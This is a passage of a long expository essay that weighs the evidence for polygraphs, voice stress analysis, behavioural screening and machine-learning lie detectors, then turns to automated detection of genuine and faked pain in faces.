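Polygraph supporters argue that critics have dismissed good evidence. Their most thorough case is a 2021 analysis by Honts and colleagues, which pooled 138 datasets containing 11,053 decisions. Honts and his colleagues are not neutral, since he has researched the comparison question test since 1980 and his coauthor Mark Handler worked for Converus, a lie-detection company. But they included as many studies as they could find, and they found no sign that publication bias had inflated the average.

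Honts and colleagues mainly measured the correlation between guilt and the test result, counting inconclusive results as halfway between "truthful" and "deceptive". The average correlation was 0.69, equivalent to an AUC of 0.91. By comparison, people who try to detect lies without a machine are right about 54% of the time. The correlation was higher in field studies (0.76) than in experiments (0.64). Honts and colleagues concluded that laboratory results apply to the real world and that accuracy rises with motivation.

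The first conclusion is stronger than the second. With so many datasets, the polygraph's success in experiments is very unlikely to be due to chance. But when the researchers analysed experiments alone, the effect of motivation was no longer statistically significant. The apparent rise therefore depends heavily on the field studies, in which confessions can make the test look better than it is. The analysis included 50 field datasets, while the 2003 committee had accepted only seven.

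Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar concluded almost the opposite in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019). They found that the quality of research had changed little since 2003 and that the test's real error rate was still unknown.

Of the 138 datasets, 59 appeared after the committee finished collecting studies, and some newer experiments are much larger. Honts and Reavy, in *The Comparison Question Polygraph Test*, tested 250 paid volunteers, compared with a median of 48 people in the earlier laboratory datasets. The additional evidence supports the committee's finding that the polygraph does better than guessing, but it's still unclear how well the test works on real suspects.

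The analysis by Honts and colleagues also doesn't justify using the polygraph for screening. It left out broad pre-employment tests, and they warned against relying on its average sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 84%. At those rates, testing the 10,000 employees would catch about nine of the ten spies and wrongly flag about 1,570 loyal people.

### Listening for stress

A polygraph examination can take hours, and the person has to be attached to the machine. According to Criminal Legal News, these limitations helped lead to voice stress analysis, which needs only a recording or a telephone call. Its developers claimed that stress from lying causes tiny tremors in the voice and that software can detect them.

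The US National Institute of Justice paid for a test of two such programs, Computer Voice Stress Analyzer and Layered Voice Analysis, in an Oklahoma jail. Researchers asked 319 recent arrestees about their drug use, ran the programs on their answers and checked the answers against urine tests. The urine tests provided unusually good ground truth for a field study because they didn't depend on confessions.

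*Voice Stress Analysis* (Damphousse, 2008) reported that voice stress programs identified an average of only 15% of the people who had lied about drug use. Overall, the programs were no better than a coin toss. Novices and experts often disagreed about what the programs showed, with correlations between 0.11 and 0.52 depending on the drug.

But people did seem to lie less when they thought software was analyzing their voices. The arrestees were significantly less likely to lie about recent drug use than those in an earlier study that used the same procedure without voice analysis. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the idea that a machine can encourage honesty without being able to detect lies. A police force that judged the software by how many people admitted using drugs might think it worked well.

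One objection is that a field test cannot show why the programs failed. In *Evaluating Layered Voice Analysis*, Harnsberger and colleagues (2009) argued for controlled laboratory tests as well, partly because researchers in the field don't know what state a speaker is in. An arrestee might lie without feeling stressed, which could explain some of the missed lies but would also be a good reason not to use stress to detect lying.

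From 2007, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions supported trials in which local councils used similar software on phone calls with people claiming welfare benefits, to help decide which claims to check more closely. A nervous caller might have been lying or might have been worried about paying the rent. The department dropped the idea in 2010 because the trials had not shown that the software worked consistently.

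### What carries over to cameras and microphones

An assistant that watches its user's expressions has the same basic problem as a polygraph. It might correctly detect that she tensed up while reading the draft email, but she could be worried about the recipients, the apology or a meeting in ten minutes. Like the examiners who could not tell which answer was a lie, the assistant could notice her tension and still ask about the wrong thing.

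Product logs can exaggerate accuracy in the same way confessions do. In the earlier example of 1,000 emails, the balanced detector flagged 36 of the 50 hidden objections. Suppose the assistant asks those 36 users whether to send the email, and 30 say no. The assistant also sends the 14 unwanted emails the detector missed, and only two of those users complain. The company would then have a record of 32 objections, of which the detector caught 30, or 94%, even though its true sensitivity is 72%. To measure sensitivity properly, the company would also have to ask a random sample of unflagged users. Machine-learning lie detectors likewise need ground truth that doesn't depend on their own output.

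The polygraph's success in experiments is weak support for passive systems, because the polygraph relies heavily on controlled questions. The examiner discusses them in advance, asks them in a planned order and compares one person's reactions a short time apart. A laptop camera records whatever the user's face does while she reads an email, drinks her coffee or hears a colleague come in. It has no comparison question to show how she looks when a different email worries her. The polygraph's AUC of 0.86 therefore can't be used to estimate how well the camera would work.

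Some of the polygraph's problems should be milder for an AI assistant. Its users are not usually under suspicion, so they have less reason to fear being disbelieved, and most have little reason to try to fool it. Unwanted emails are also likely to be far more common than spies, so at the same accuracy, a smaller share of the assistant's alarms would be false.

The biggest difference from the polygraph is that an assistant that suspects an objection can check by showing the user the final text and the recipients, and asking whether to send it. The National Research Council noted that doctors sometimes screen people with an imperfect test because they can follow it with a more accurate one, but that no such follow-up test exists for the polygraph.

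## Can AI tell lies from truth?

A machine-learning lie detector takes a recording or a transcript and estimates the chance that the speaker is lying. It needs no examiner and no sensors on the body. Developers often justify such systems by pointing out how badly people detect lies.

People are bad at telling lies from truth. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled experiments in which 24,483 people judged lies and truths without training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They judged 61% of the truths correctly but only 47% of the lies. They also did better with lies they could hear than with lies they could only see.

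This poor result is partly due to how researchers set up the test. Usually half the statements are lies, which lowers the scores of trusting people. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses the same data to account for this. With the same two accuracy rates, for truths and for lies, someone who heard nine truths for every lie would be right about 60% of the time.

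Software could easily beat people at detecting lies if people fail because they watch for the wrong cues, but it would have much less to work with if they fail because liars and truth-tellers hardly differ. Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond compared these two explanations in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) and found more support for the second, that the cues are weak.

### Weak cues and lucky studies

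In 2003, Bella DePaulo and colleagues reviewed research on 158 possible signs of lying. Most had no clear link with lying, and the links they found were generally weak. For example, liars tended to give fewer details and to sound more tense.

Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, use a formula that turns the strength of a cue into an accuracy:

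accuracy = Φ(*g* / 2)

Here *g* is the gap between the average liar and the average truth-teller, measured in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula assumes equal numbers of lies and truths. Single verbal cues counted by software had an average *g* of 0.26, which gives 55% accuracy. The number of checkable details had a *g* of 0.49, which gives 60%. A single cue would need a *g* of about 2.6 to reach 90% accuracy, which is larger than the gap between men's and women's heights.

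Some studies have reported much stronger cues. In *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019), the psychologist Timothy Luke used simulations to show how small studies and selective publication could produce such results. When researchers compare 20 liars with 20 truth-tellers on a cue unrelated to lying, the difference is statistically significant only if it reaches about 0.64 standard deviations by chance. If journals publish mainly significant results, readers will see reports of strong cues that do not exist. Luke told Smithsonian Magazine that if researchers have not found large effects by now, there are probably none to find.

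Common beliefs about how liars behave can be backwards. Medical Xpress (2018) describes a game in which players could lie whenever they liked. Researchers coded more than 1,100 of their utterances for 19 possible cues, such as pauses and shifts in gaze. Listeners were quick to notice the cues people commonly associate with lying, but speakers were more likely to produce them when telling the truth.

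Combining cues helps, but it also creates new ways to be fooled. Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues studied people who had made public appeals about a crime, some of whom had committed it themselves. According to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*, a combination of raised eyebrows, smiles, fewer words and tentative phrases such as "I guess" separated honest from deceptive appeals with 90% accuracy. When ten Brinke tried the same combination on new cases, it failed. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, thinks this problem is general in research on cues because researchers often fit their models too closely to one set of people and seldom test them on another.

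### Microexpressions and airport screening

The best-known theory of why lies should show, proposed by Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen in 1969, is that liars cannot fully suppress their feelings, so some leak out. They expected most leakage from the legs and feet and least from the face, because people have more reason to control their faces. A microexpression was supposed to be an exception, a true emotion that appears on the face for a fraction of a second before the liar can hide it.

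In 2008 Stephen Porter and Leanne ten Brinke showed people disgusting, sad, frightening and happy pictures, and asked them to respond with either a genuine or a false expression. They examined the recordings frame by frame and found microexpressions in about 2% of the 697 expressions. A detector that relied on microexpressions would therefore have missed nearly all the false expressions, even if microexpressions never appeared in genuine ones. In 2019 Sarah Jordan and colleagues tested a commercial course that teaches people to spot microexpressions. People who took it were no better at detecting lies than people who had sham training or none.

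By then the US Transportation Security Administration had spent years looking for behavioural signs of danger in airports. Its SPOT programme drew partly on Ekman's work. Officers watched passengers for signs of stress, fear and deception, added up points for each sign, and sent people with high scores for extra screening.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2010 that the Transportation Security Administration had introduced SPOT nationwide without first validating its scientific basis. In 2013 the auditors reported that SPOT had cost about $900 million since 2007. They recommended limiting further funding because the evidence did not show that officers could identify dangerous passengers from their behaviour. The Department of Homeland Security had commissioned a study in which SPOT identified more high-risk passengers than random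 selection did, but the auditors thought the study's data and methods were too weak to show that the programme worked.

The agency later shortened its list to 36 signs. In 2017 the auditors checked the agency's supporting sources and found no valid evidence for 28 of the signs.

A camera could detect a facial movement lasting a twenty-fifth of a second better than an officer could. But that would not make microexpressions more common among liars, and someone would still have to specify which brief movements matter.

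### How to build a lie detector

Developers train a lie detector much as they train an emotion classifier, but with recordings or texts labelled as lies or truths. For video, the software typically measures gaze as well as action units, and turns the sound into a picture of its frequencies over time. For transcripts, it may count certain kinds of words or convert the text into lists of numbers. Developers usually classify a statement as a lie if the software scores it above 0.5, then check how often these classifications match the labels.

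Datasets are small, so many researchers test by cross-validation. They split the data into, say, four parts, train on three, test on the fourth, and repeat until every part has been the test set. This stops a model from scoring well by memorising particular clips, but the model can still exploit anything else that the training and test clips have in common.

### What the courtroom videos teach

A widely used set of videos comes largely from real trials, where people have strong reasons to lie well. It contains 121 clips of 56 speakers, averaging 28 seconds each (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2025, *SVC 2025*). Its creators labelled statements deceptive if the trial ended in a guilty verdict, and truthful if it ended in acquittal or the courts later exonerated the person.

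But a jury decides whether someone committed a crime, not whether each 28-second statement is true. A guilty defendant may truthfully describe what she had for breakfast. Juries also make mistakes, and if a defendant's manner influenced the jury, software trained on verdicts would partly learn what jurors distrust.

The clips contain other clues to their labels. Some of the truthful ones are testimonies from the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, while other clips come from television programmes about crime. A network could learn the look of each source, or learn to recognise individual people. If one defendant appears in four clips, all labelled as lies, and three of them are in the training data, the network can get the fourth right by recognising her glasses.

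*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) tested several systems on these clips and on a laboratory set called MU3D, in which 80 people each told two truths and two lies about people they liked or disliked. Because every speaker lied half the time, recognising the speaker doesn't help a system detect lies. The table gives the accuracy of one kind of neural network, trained and tested separately on each set.

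| What the network received | Courtroom clips | Laboratory clips |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 64.5% | 64.1% |
| Voice | 60.9% | 60.4% |
| Video | 82.1% | 54.1% |
| All three | 83.5% | 60.4% |

Words and voice worked about equally well in both settings, but video fell from the best source of information in the courtroom clips to little better than chance with the volunteers. Miah and colleagues suggest that real defendants show signs of lying that the volunteers, who had followed a script, could hide. That is possible, but the researchers divided the courtroom clips into four parts balanced between lies and truths, which does not by itself keep each speaker's clips in the same part. A network that had learned to recognise people or programmes would be expected to produce the same pattern.

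The small number of clips adds uncertainty. Even if all 121 were independent, a score of 82% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points in either direction. The real margin is wider because many clips share a speaker and so are not independent.

### What words contribute

Lie detectors that use only words have a better record. Loconte and colleagues reviewed 25 years of research on them and pooled results from 3,653 models. They estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% on tests with equal numbers of lies and truths. That is far above the 54% that people manage and slightly above the roughly 70% that experts reach when they code statements by hand.

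The average includes some very easy tests. The most reused dataset is a set of hotel reviews. Researchers scraped the genuine ones from TripAdvisor and paid online workers to write the fakes. A model can score well by learning differences in how the two groups write, even if those differences have nothing to do with lying. Miah and colleagues' best result, 92%, came from a language model with extra training on these reviews.

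Researchers had tested only about 24% of the models in the review on an independent dataset. Testing on new data lowered the expected accuracy by 4.7 percentage points on average, and in some earlier studies accuracy fell to chance. A model that had learned to recognise false opinions, for example, could fail on false intentions. Loconte and colleagues estimated 62% accuracy for in-person experiments and 80.5% for online ones, though they attribute some of the difference to the larger amounts of training data available online.

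On average, large language models scored 1.2 percentage points below simple statistical models, while smaller language models with extra training on lies scored 3.5 points above them. The newest models could do better, since only 12 of the reports in that comparison used large language models, mostly without extra training, and the researchers stopped searching for reports in March 2025.

Miah and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, transcripts and a few labelled examples, without training it further. It was right on 80% of the courtroom clips but only 56% of the laboratory clips. RoBERTa, a much smaller model, reached 68% on the laboratory clips after training on them.

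When the researchers asked language models for their reasons, they repeated familiar ideas about liars. One sample consisted of 86 hotel reviews for which Meta's LLaMA 3.1 had mentioned specific detail in its reasoning. It labelled all 67 reviews that lacked detail as fake, although 13 were genuine, and judged the other 19 genuine, although seven were fake. In the laboratory clips, it cited vagueness as a sign of lying 16 times and was wrong 11 times. Giving fewer details is probably the best-established sign of lying, but many honest people are vague when they talk about their friends.

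### What face and voice add

In the laboratory clips, adding voice and video to the words lowered the network's accuracy from 64% to 60%. Extra inputs give a model more chances to learn coincidental patterns, especially when it has only a few hundred examples.

Voice alone still did better than guessing on those clips. However, Miah and colleagues obtained their voice measurements from Whisper, a program designed to transcribe speech, so the measurements may contain information about the words as well as the tone.

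In *Deception Detection in Dyadic Exchanges Using Multimodal Machine Learning*, Samuels, Rugolon and colleagues (2025) excluded the speakers' words from their analysis. They seated 22 pairs of Swedish strangers face to face. One person in each pair completed seven sentences, such as "One of my most cherished memories is when…", and the other asked questions. The speaker invented every answer in 10 pairs and told the truth in the other 12.

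Software using only facial movements and gaze was right 36% to 55% of the time. Always answering "truth" would have scored 55%. Software using pitch, loudness and similar voice measurements scored 64% to 68%. The listeners scored 59%, mainly because they trusted almost everyone and caught only one of the ten liars.

According to the study's abstract, the best accuracy was 71%, achieved by using both people's faces and voices. In the detailed results, however, that combination was only 50% accurate. The best system, at 77%, used both voices but only the speaker's face. It classified no truthful speakers as liars and correctly identified half the liars.

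The 77% score comes from getting 17 of 22 pairs right, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 90%. The researchers also tried 24 combinations of inputs and methods. If all 24 had performed at chance, independently of one another, there would have been about an 18% chance that at least one would get 17 or more pairs right. The test also included only 12 truthful speakers, so a system that mislabels one honest person in five as a liar could still mislabel none of them by luck.

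### New people and new kinds of lie

Larger datasets come from television. DOLOS contains 1,675 short clips from a British comedy game show in which 213 people tell true or false stories about themselves. In one example, a player says, "I have passed a toilet roll under the cubicle wall to Madonna!", and the other team questions her before deciding that it is a lie. The producers know which stories are true, so the labels are much more reliable than verdicts. But the players are public figures trying to be entertaining, and little happens to them if they fail.

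*SVC 2025* was a competition that tested whether detectors could handle unfamiliar material. Teams could train on the courtroom clips, MU3D and another laboratory set, Bag-of-Lies, in which people described pictures truthfully or falsely. Lin, Mai and colleagues, who came second, report in *Multi-source Multimodal Progressive Domain Adaption for Audio-Visual Deception Detection* (2025) that the final test used DOLOS and another dataset. The best of 21 teams was right 62.4% of the time.

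*SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the next competition, in which the winning team reached 71.4%. Its system turned measurements of action units and emotions into written descriptions and used a language model to interpret them. The runner-up scored 57.6%, but its other results suggest that it gave nearly every clip the same answer. If so, the winner scored about 14 points higher than a system that made almost no use of the clips. This is the best evidence so far that what a detector learns from one dataset can help it on another, although the other teams' results show how hard this is to achieve.

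*DecepGPT* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system, a multimodal model trained to produce reports that list visual cues, vocal cues, an argument and a conclusion. To create the training examples, the researchers used AI models to describe what people did in existing clips and to reason from those descriptions to a verdict. Human annotators then corrected the results.

| Test clips | Always giving the commoner answer | Trained on the same dataset | Trained only on two other datasets |
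|---|---|---|---|
| DOLOS | 53.7% | 73.2% | 63.5% |
| Bag-of-Lies | 50.2% | 63.5% | 59.6% |
| MU3D | 50.0% | 61.3% | 57.2% |

DecepGPT did better than the specialised systems it was compared with, on both familiar and unfamiliar data. But it lost between four and ten points when tested on a new dataset, and on MU3D it did only slightly better than guessing.

Huang and colleagues also collected 1,695 clips from the U.S., German, Vietnamese and Bulgarian versions of the game show *To Tell the Truth*, in which three contestants claim the same identity and two of them are impostors. When the training and test clips came from the same country, DecepGPT was right between 61% and 65% of the time. That is less accurate than calling every contestant an impostor, which would be right 67% of the time.

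The written reports make some mistakes easier to find. If a report says the speaker looked away, an investigator can replay the video and check. But confirming that she did does not show that looking away is a sign of lying, and a fluent argument may make a weak cue seem stronger than it is. Miah and colleagues found that asking language models for reasons did not consistently make their verdicts more accurate.

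### An automated interview at the border

The European Union paid for iBorderCtrl, a project to screen travellers for signs of lying. It ran from 2016 to 2019 and cost about €4.5 million, with pilots planned in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Travellers would upload their documents from home and answer questions from an animated border guard while a webcam recorded them. Software scored them on tiny facial movements that supposedly revealed deceit, and border guards could use the score to decide whom to check more closely.

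The software grew out of Silent Talker, a system that researchers at Manchester Metropolitan University had developed. They tested the border version on about 30 volunteers, who either told the truth or acted out a lie about what they had packed in a suitcase. The software was right about three-quarters of the time. Because the test was small and staged, it could not show how well the software would work on tired travelers at a real border crossing.

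A reporter for *The Intercept* tried the system at the Serbian-Hungarian border in 2019. She answered honestly, but it classified four of her 16 answers as false. One traveller's experience cannot establish an error rate, but it does show that an honest person would not know which facial movement had caused an error. As in polygraph screening, even a much better detector would flag far more honest people than smugglers.

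The project's defenders could fairly argue that border guards already judge people by their manner, and do it badly. But guards can also ask a traveller to open a suitcase, and they could check suitcases at random without analysing anyone's face.

### What people do with the verdict

Developers often say that software will only advise and a person will decide. Loconte and colleagues cite experiments in which human involvement made an accurate lie detector less accurate, and others suggesting that people can rely too much on an algorithm.

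In 2024 Alicia von Schenk and colleagues studied how AI advice affects accusations of lying. They trained a language model on true and false statements about people's weekend plans, and it was right about two-thirds of the time. They then asked other people to judge statements for money, with or without the model's help.

People without the algorithm rarely accused anyone of lying. When people could choose whether to see its prediction, only about a third did, but they usually followed it, even when that meant accusing someone. They were more willing to accuse on its advice than people who received the same prediction without asking.

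People's reluctance to accuse others of lying protects liars, but also honest people who would be wrongly accused. A tool that removes this reluctance without being very accurate can do more harm than people would expect from its accuracy. If a detector labels a third of truthful statements as lies and everyone follows it, a third of honest speakers will face an accusation, many of them from people who would otherwise have believed them.

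### Would larger models and datasets close the gap?

One reason to think AI could get better at detecting lies is that researchers have used so little data. The largest video collections contain about 1,700 clips, which is tiny by the standards of modern AI. Models also discard much of each recording. DecepGPT used only eight frames from each video, so it could easily miss a brief movement.

Weak cues can also add up. If a model combines *n* independent cues of equal strength *g*, their combined strength is *g*√*n*. With a *g* of 0.26, one cue gives 55% accuracy, 16 give about 70%, and 100 would give about 90%. A large model might also learn how these cues vary with the topic and the speaker, which a fixed list of cues cannot capture.

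The formula assumes that the cues are independent, but a nervous speaker may pause, say "um" and leave out details all at once, so observing all three adds less than the formula implies. Loconte and colleagues cite an estimate that combining cues could theoretically reach about 68%.

They also point out that very different methods, from hand-coding statements to machine learning, have ended up at 70% to 75% accuracy. This may be because words contain limited information about lying, but wrong labels could produce a similar ceiling. If 15% of labels were wrong at random, a detector that was actually right 85% of the time would score only about 75%.

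The review gives mixed support to that explanation. Studies that inferred who was lying from indirect evidence, such as verdicts, had lower accuracy than those with the best labels, which could check each statement. But accuracy was higher still in studies that told people to lie or be honest without checking what they said. Better labels might therefore lower the published figures in many cases, by removing easy differences between liars and truth-tellers.

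Loconte and colleagues nevertheless favour building a large shared collection of lies in many languages and training a model on all of it. They also suggest freezing the finished model before collecting the data that will test it. This would be a much fairer test than another competition using familiar clips, particularly if each new speaker both lied and told the truth about things that researchers could check.

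On the pessimistic view, more data would not help because lying takes many forms. Inventing a holiday, leaving out an awkward fact and repeating a rehearsed alibi place different demands on the speaker. Liars can also adapt. If they learned that a detector rated detailed stories as more truthful, they could add details, making detail a less useful cue. A stable cue would have to work across speakers, subjects, cultures and motives, and no one has found one.

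Some police experts reply that laboratory lies are too trivial to produce strong signs, so we can learn little from the research about murderers or spies. But high stakes can also unsettle honest people, as happens with the polygraph. Bond and DePaulo found that both liars and truth-tellers look more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed.

The trivial lies that critics object to in deception studies resemble the ones an AI assistant is likely to encounter. People tell most everyday lies to be polite or avoid embarrassment, and feel little guilt or anxiety about them. The user who says "fine" to end a conversation about a draft email is telling this kind of lie. She doesn't need to invent a story or fear punishment, and her one-word answer contains no details for a language model to count.

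## Can AI recognise pain and distress, and tell them from pretence?

The best evidence that software can read a person's state from the face comes from research on pain. Severe pain can move the face whether or not the person wants it to, which gives software much more to detect than a polite "fine" does. Researchers also often know the physical cause, because they put someone's arm in ice water or watched a nurse prick a baby's heel. And the software only has to judge whether the patient is in pain now, so it can ignore most of what else the person might feel or intend.

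People's faces also respond to pain fairly consistently. *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* (Prkachin and Hammal, 2021) cites a review of 37 studies in which four kinds of facial movement distinguished pain from no pain: lowering the brows, tightening the muscles around the eyes, wrinkling the nose or raising the upper lip, and opening the mouth. Patients with clinical pain also closed their eyes. The same movements indicated pain in people with and without cognitive impairment, and babies and young children make similar ones.

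Researchers often combine several of these movements into one number, the Prkachin Solomon Pain Index:

pain score = brow lowering + eye tightening + nose wrinkling or lip raising + eye closure

Each of the first three terms runs from 0 to 5 and eye closure counts as 0 or 1, so the maximum is 16. A patient with a slightly lowered brow (2), clearly tightened eyes (3), a trace of nose wrinkling (1) and open eyes (0) would score 6. The index measures how much pain a face shows, which may differ from how much the patient feels.

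### Real and faked pain

For *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions Displayed During Posed and Genuine Pain* (2009), Littlewort, Bartlett and Lee filmed 26 students who held a forearm in water for three one-minute periods. In the first, the water was at a mild 20°C. In the second, it was still at 20°C, but the students pretended to be in pain and tried to convince an expert. In the third, it was at 3°C, and the pain was real. When 170 untrained observers watched the videos and guessed which pain was real, they were right 49% of the time.

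The researchers' software measured 20 facial movements in every frame. They then trained a second classifier to separate real pain from faked pain, and always tested it on a student who was not in its training data. When choosing between a real and a faked expression, it was right 88% of the time.

The comparison with people slightly overstates the software's advantage, because the observers judged one video at a time while the software chose between two, which is easier. Under the usual statistical assumptions, 88% on pairs corresponds to about 80% on single videos. The team's first classifier reached an AUC of only 0.72, and the score rose to 88% after they changed how they summarised the movements of the same 26 students. Every student faked the pain before feeling it, so they had to imagine it. Someone who remembers a real injury might fake pain more convincingly.

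In a better-known study from 2014, Marian Bartlett and colleagues used the cold-water method again, with 205 observers in two experiments, according to University at Buffalo's *OUCH! Computer system spots fake expressions of pain better than people* (2014). The software was right 85% of the time. Untrained observers did no better than chance, and training raised their accuracy to only 55%. IASP's *Decoding Fake Pain*, a commentary by the pain researcher Katja Wiech, explains that in training, observers watched pairs of videos of the same person and the experimenters told them which was fake.

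People who faked pain used the same facial muscles as people who felt it, according to UC San Diego, so no single movement gave them away. The difference was in the timing, and the most useful clue was the mouth, which fakers opened and closed too regularly. In the earlier study, the most useful single movement was the lowered brow. Nine of the 26 students lowered their brows much more when faking, and none lowered them much more when the pain was real.

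Nobody appears to have independently replicated the machine's result. Three of the four researchers behind the 2014 study had also run the 2009 one. *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment*, a 2026 review, reports only a few studies of whether pain is genuine and describes these two cold-water experiments. Alkhouli, Al-Nerabieah and Dashash (2023), in *Analyzing facial action units in children to differentiate genuine and fake pain*, studied a much larger group, 300 Syrian children who had a dental injection and then mimicked how it had felt. But they looked for links between action units and pain levels rather than testing whether software can classify a new child.

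People may also notice more than their guesses suggest. In *Unveiling the Truth in Pain*, Zanelli, Lui and colleagues (2025) showed 24 women short clips of people who were in pain or faking it, without telling them that some were faking. The women rated the faked expressions as more intense than the real ones (5.2 against 4.2 out of 10), but thought the people faking felt less pain (3.5 against 4.0). The difference in perceived pain is statistically clear but small compared with the spread of the ratings. With a difference that small, a random genuine clip would get a higher pain rating than a random faked one only about 55% of the time, which is close to what trained observers achieved in the cold-water study.

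Insurers, courts and doctors who suspect a patient of lying are the obvious customers for software that detects faked pain. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claimants are faking, and the software correctly classifies 85% of each group. It would catch about 43 of the fakers and wrongly flag about 143 people in real pain. Wiech worried most about people who express real pain in an unusual way. Many claimants would also fit neither category. For example, a man with a bad back may exaggerate real pain in front of a doctor who seems not to believe him.

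Prkachin and Hammal accept that real and simulated pain look different, but note that the known differences are mostly small and were found in highly artificial conditions. They thought forensic products would be open to abuse and unlikely to provide useful evidence. That seems right for now, because we can learn little from a student acting for one minute about a claimant who has had months to practise, or about pain that has lasted for years.

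### The Duchenne smile

The best-known supposed sign of genuine pleasure is the Duchenne smile, named after the French neurologist Duchenne de Boulogne. In this smile, one muscle pulls up the corners of the lips, and another, around the eye, raises the cheeks, narrows the eyes and may cause crow's feet. The eye muscle's movement, called the "Duchenne marker", is supposed to distinguish a smile of enjoyment from a polite one.

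According to *Analysis of eye movements in the judgment of enjoyment and non-enjoyment smiles*, several studies found that people were more likely to show Duchenne smiles when something pleasant happened and when they reported positive feelings. *Darwin's Duchenne* reports that babies also respond to pleasant events with these smiles more often than with other kinds.

But people can also produce the marker on request, and they sometimes show it in unpleasant circumstances. Its absence doesn't reliably indicate a lack of enjoyment either, since most of the judo winners didn't give the full smile. Cosmetic treatment can also remove it. *A Novel Test of the Duchenne Marker* (Etcoff, Stock and colleagues, 2021) used photographs of patients before and after botulinum toxin injections for crow's feet, which paralyse part of the muscle around the eye. Software that relied on those wrinkles would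 probably underrate these patients' enjoyment.

A more serious problem is that the same eye muscle also tightens in pain, and this tightening counts towards the pain index. Babies often narrow their eyes when they cry. In the 2009 cold-water study, the six movements that increased most during real pain included both parts of the Duchenne smile, the raised lip corners and the raised cheeks. These are averages over a minute, so they don't show that the students were grinning, and the detectors may have misclassified some grimaces as smiles. Still, a program that looked only for those two movements might have classified the students' pain as enjoyment. Narrowed eyes may be better evidence of how strong a feeling is than of whether it is pleasant.

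Timing helps to tell smiles apart, as it does with pain. Prkachin and Hammal describe an automated analysis by Zara Ambadar and colleagues in which smiles that looked polite, amused or embarrassed differed in speed, duration and accompanying head movements. *Detection of Genuine and Posed Facial Expressions of Emotion* (2020) cites many attempts to separate posed from spontaneous expressions automatically, including one for smiles that combined action units with three-dimensional facial landmarks.

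The meaning of such a classifier's score depends first on how the researchers obtained the two kinds of smile. If the posed smiles came from people following an instruction and the spontaneous ones from people watching comedy, the classifier may learn the difference between those two tasks. A smile can also be spontaneous without expressing enjoyment. *No smile like another* describes people smiling when they are sad or embarrassed, or out of politeness. Hoque's frustrated participants smiled without being asked, so a perfect detector of posed smiles should class their smiles as spontaneous. A developer who took "spontaneous" to mean "pleased" would then misread them.

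Scores also depend on how well the software measures facial movements. Littlewort and colleagues' detectors had an average AUC of 0.93 on posed movements and 0.77 on spontaneous ones, which were weaker and included speech. The AUC fell only from 0.97 to 0.92 for raised lip corners, but from 0.98 to 0.73 for a lowered brow. An assistant with similar software would detect a smile more reliably than a frown.

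### Patients who cannot say that they hurt

Doctors usually treat a patient's own report as the standard for pain, but babies can't give one and people with advanced dementia often can't give a reliable one. When staff can't rely on asking the patient, software that reads faces could help even if it were only modestly more accurate than a busy nurse's impression.

Many published results are impressive. Prkachin and Hammal describe a system that recognised pain expressions with an AUC of 0.86 in older people with dementia and 0.85 in those without. Researchers have also photographed newborns during a heel prick and while they rested, cried, felt a puff of air or had their skin rubbed. Software distinguished the heel-prick photographs from the others with 88% accuracy, and a later system reached an AUC of 0.93. The air puffs and rubbing make this a better test than comparing pain with sleep,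 because a baby may grimace at any sudden sensation.

But the ground truth often comes from the face. In the dementia study, software used people's faces to predict their scores on the pain index, which is also scored from the face. An AUC of 0.86 therefore means that the software agreed well with people who code facial movements. It doesn't measure whether the software can detect pain that doesn't show on the face.

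Scores tend to be lower when recordings are labelled by the cause of the pain. BioVid contains recordings of 87 people, made while they received either no heat or harmless heat at one of four painful intensities. *Potential applications of artificial intelligence in pain management*, a review from 2026, reports that a leading system in 2022 distinguished no pain from the strongest heat in 73.2% of cases when tested on people it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing. These were the two easiest conditions to separate, and some people's faces probably hardly changed.

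The product with the most evidence is PainChek, an app that staff point at a patient's face. Its AI checks a three-second scan for nine facial signs of pain. Staff then fill in a checklist of 33 other signs, such as groaning, guarding part of the body or sleeping badly. Each sign scores one point, and a total of 6 or less means "no pain". A patient with all nine facial signs and no others would score 9, which counts as mild pain, so the AI alone cannot give a score for moderate or severe pain.

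Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff (2025), in *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, tested the PainChek app on 63 people with dementia in two London hospitals. They compared it with two scales that staff fill in by watching the patient, the Abbey Pain Scale and PAINAD (Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia). PainChek's scores correlated with PAINAD's at 0.53 when patients were resting and 0.79 after they had moved, and the researchers concluded that the app was valid and reliable. But the scales gave different figures for how many patients were in pain.

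| Scale | Pain at rest | Pain after movement |
|---|---|---|
| PainChek | 14% of assessments | 33% of assessments |
| PAINAD | 40% of patients | 51% of patients |
| Abbey Pain Scale | 43% of patients | Not used |

Scores on two scales can rise and fall together even if the scales set different thresholds for pain. PainChek may have missed many patients in pain, or the other scales may have counted ordinary discomfort as pain. The study can't show which, because all three scales depend on an observer and most of the patients couldn't say whether they were in pain. The same researcher also filled in all three scales for each patient, which could have made them agree more than if different people had done so.

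In *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool*, Mak, Burack and colleagues (2025) studied 103 residents of US nursing homes with moderate to severe cognitive impairment. Two people assessed each resident separately, one with PainChek and one with the Abbey scale. The tools agreed in 93% of cases of no pain, 69% of mild pain, 75% of moderate pain and 83% of severe pain. PainChek also gave more consistent results than the Abbey scale when repeated. Its predictive value for severe pain was only 38%, probably because few residents had it. Two of the five researchers worked for PainChek.

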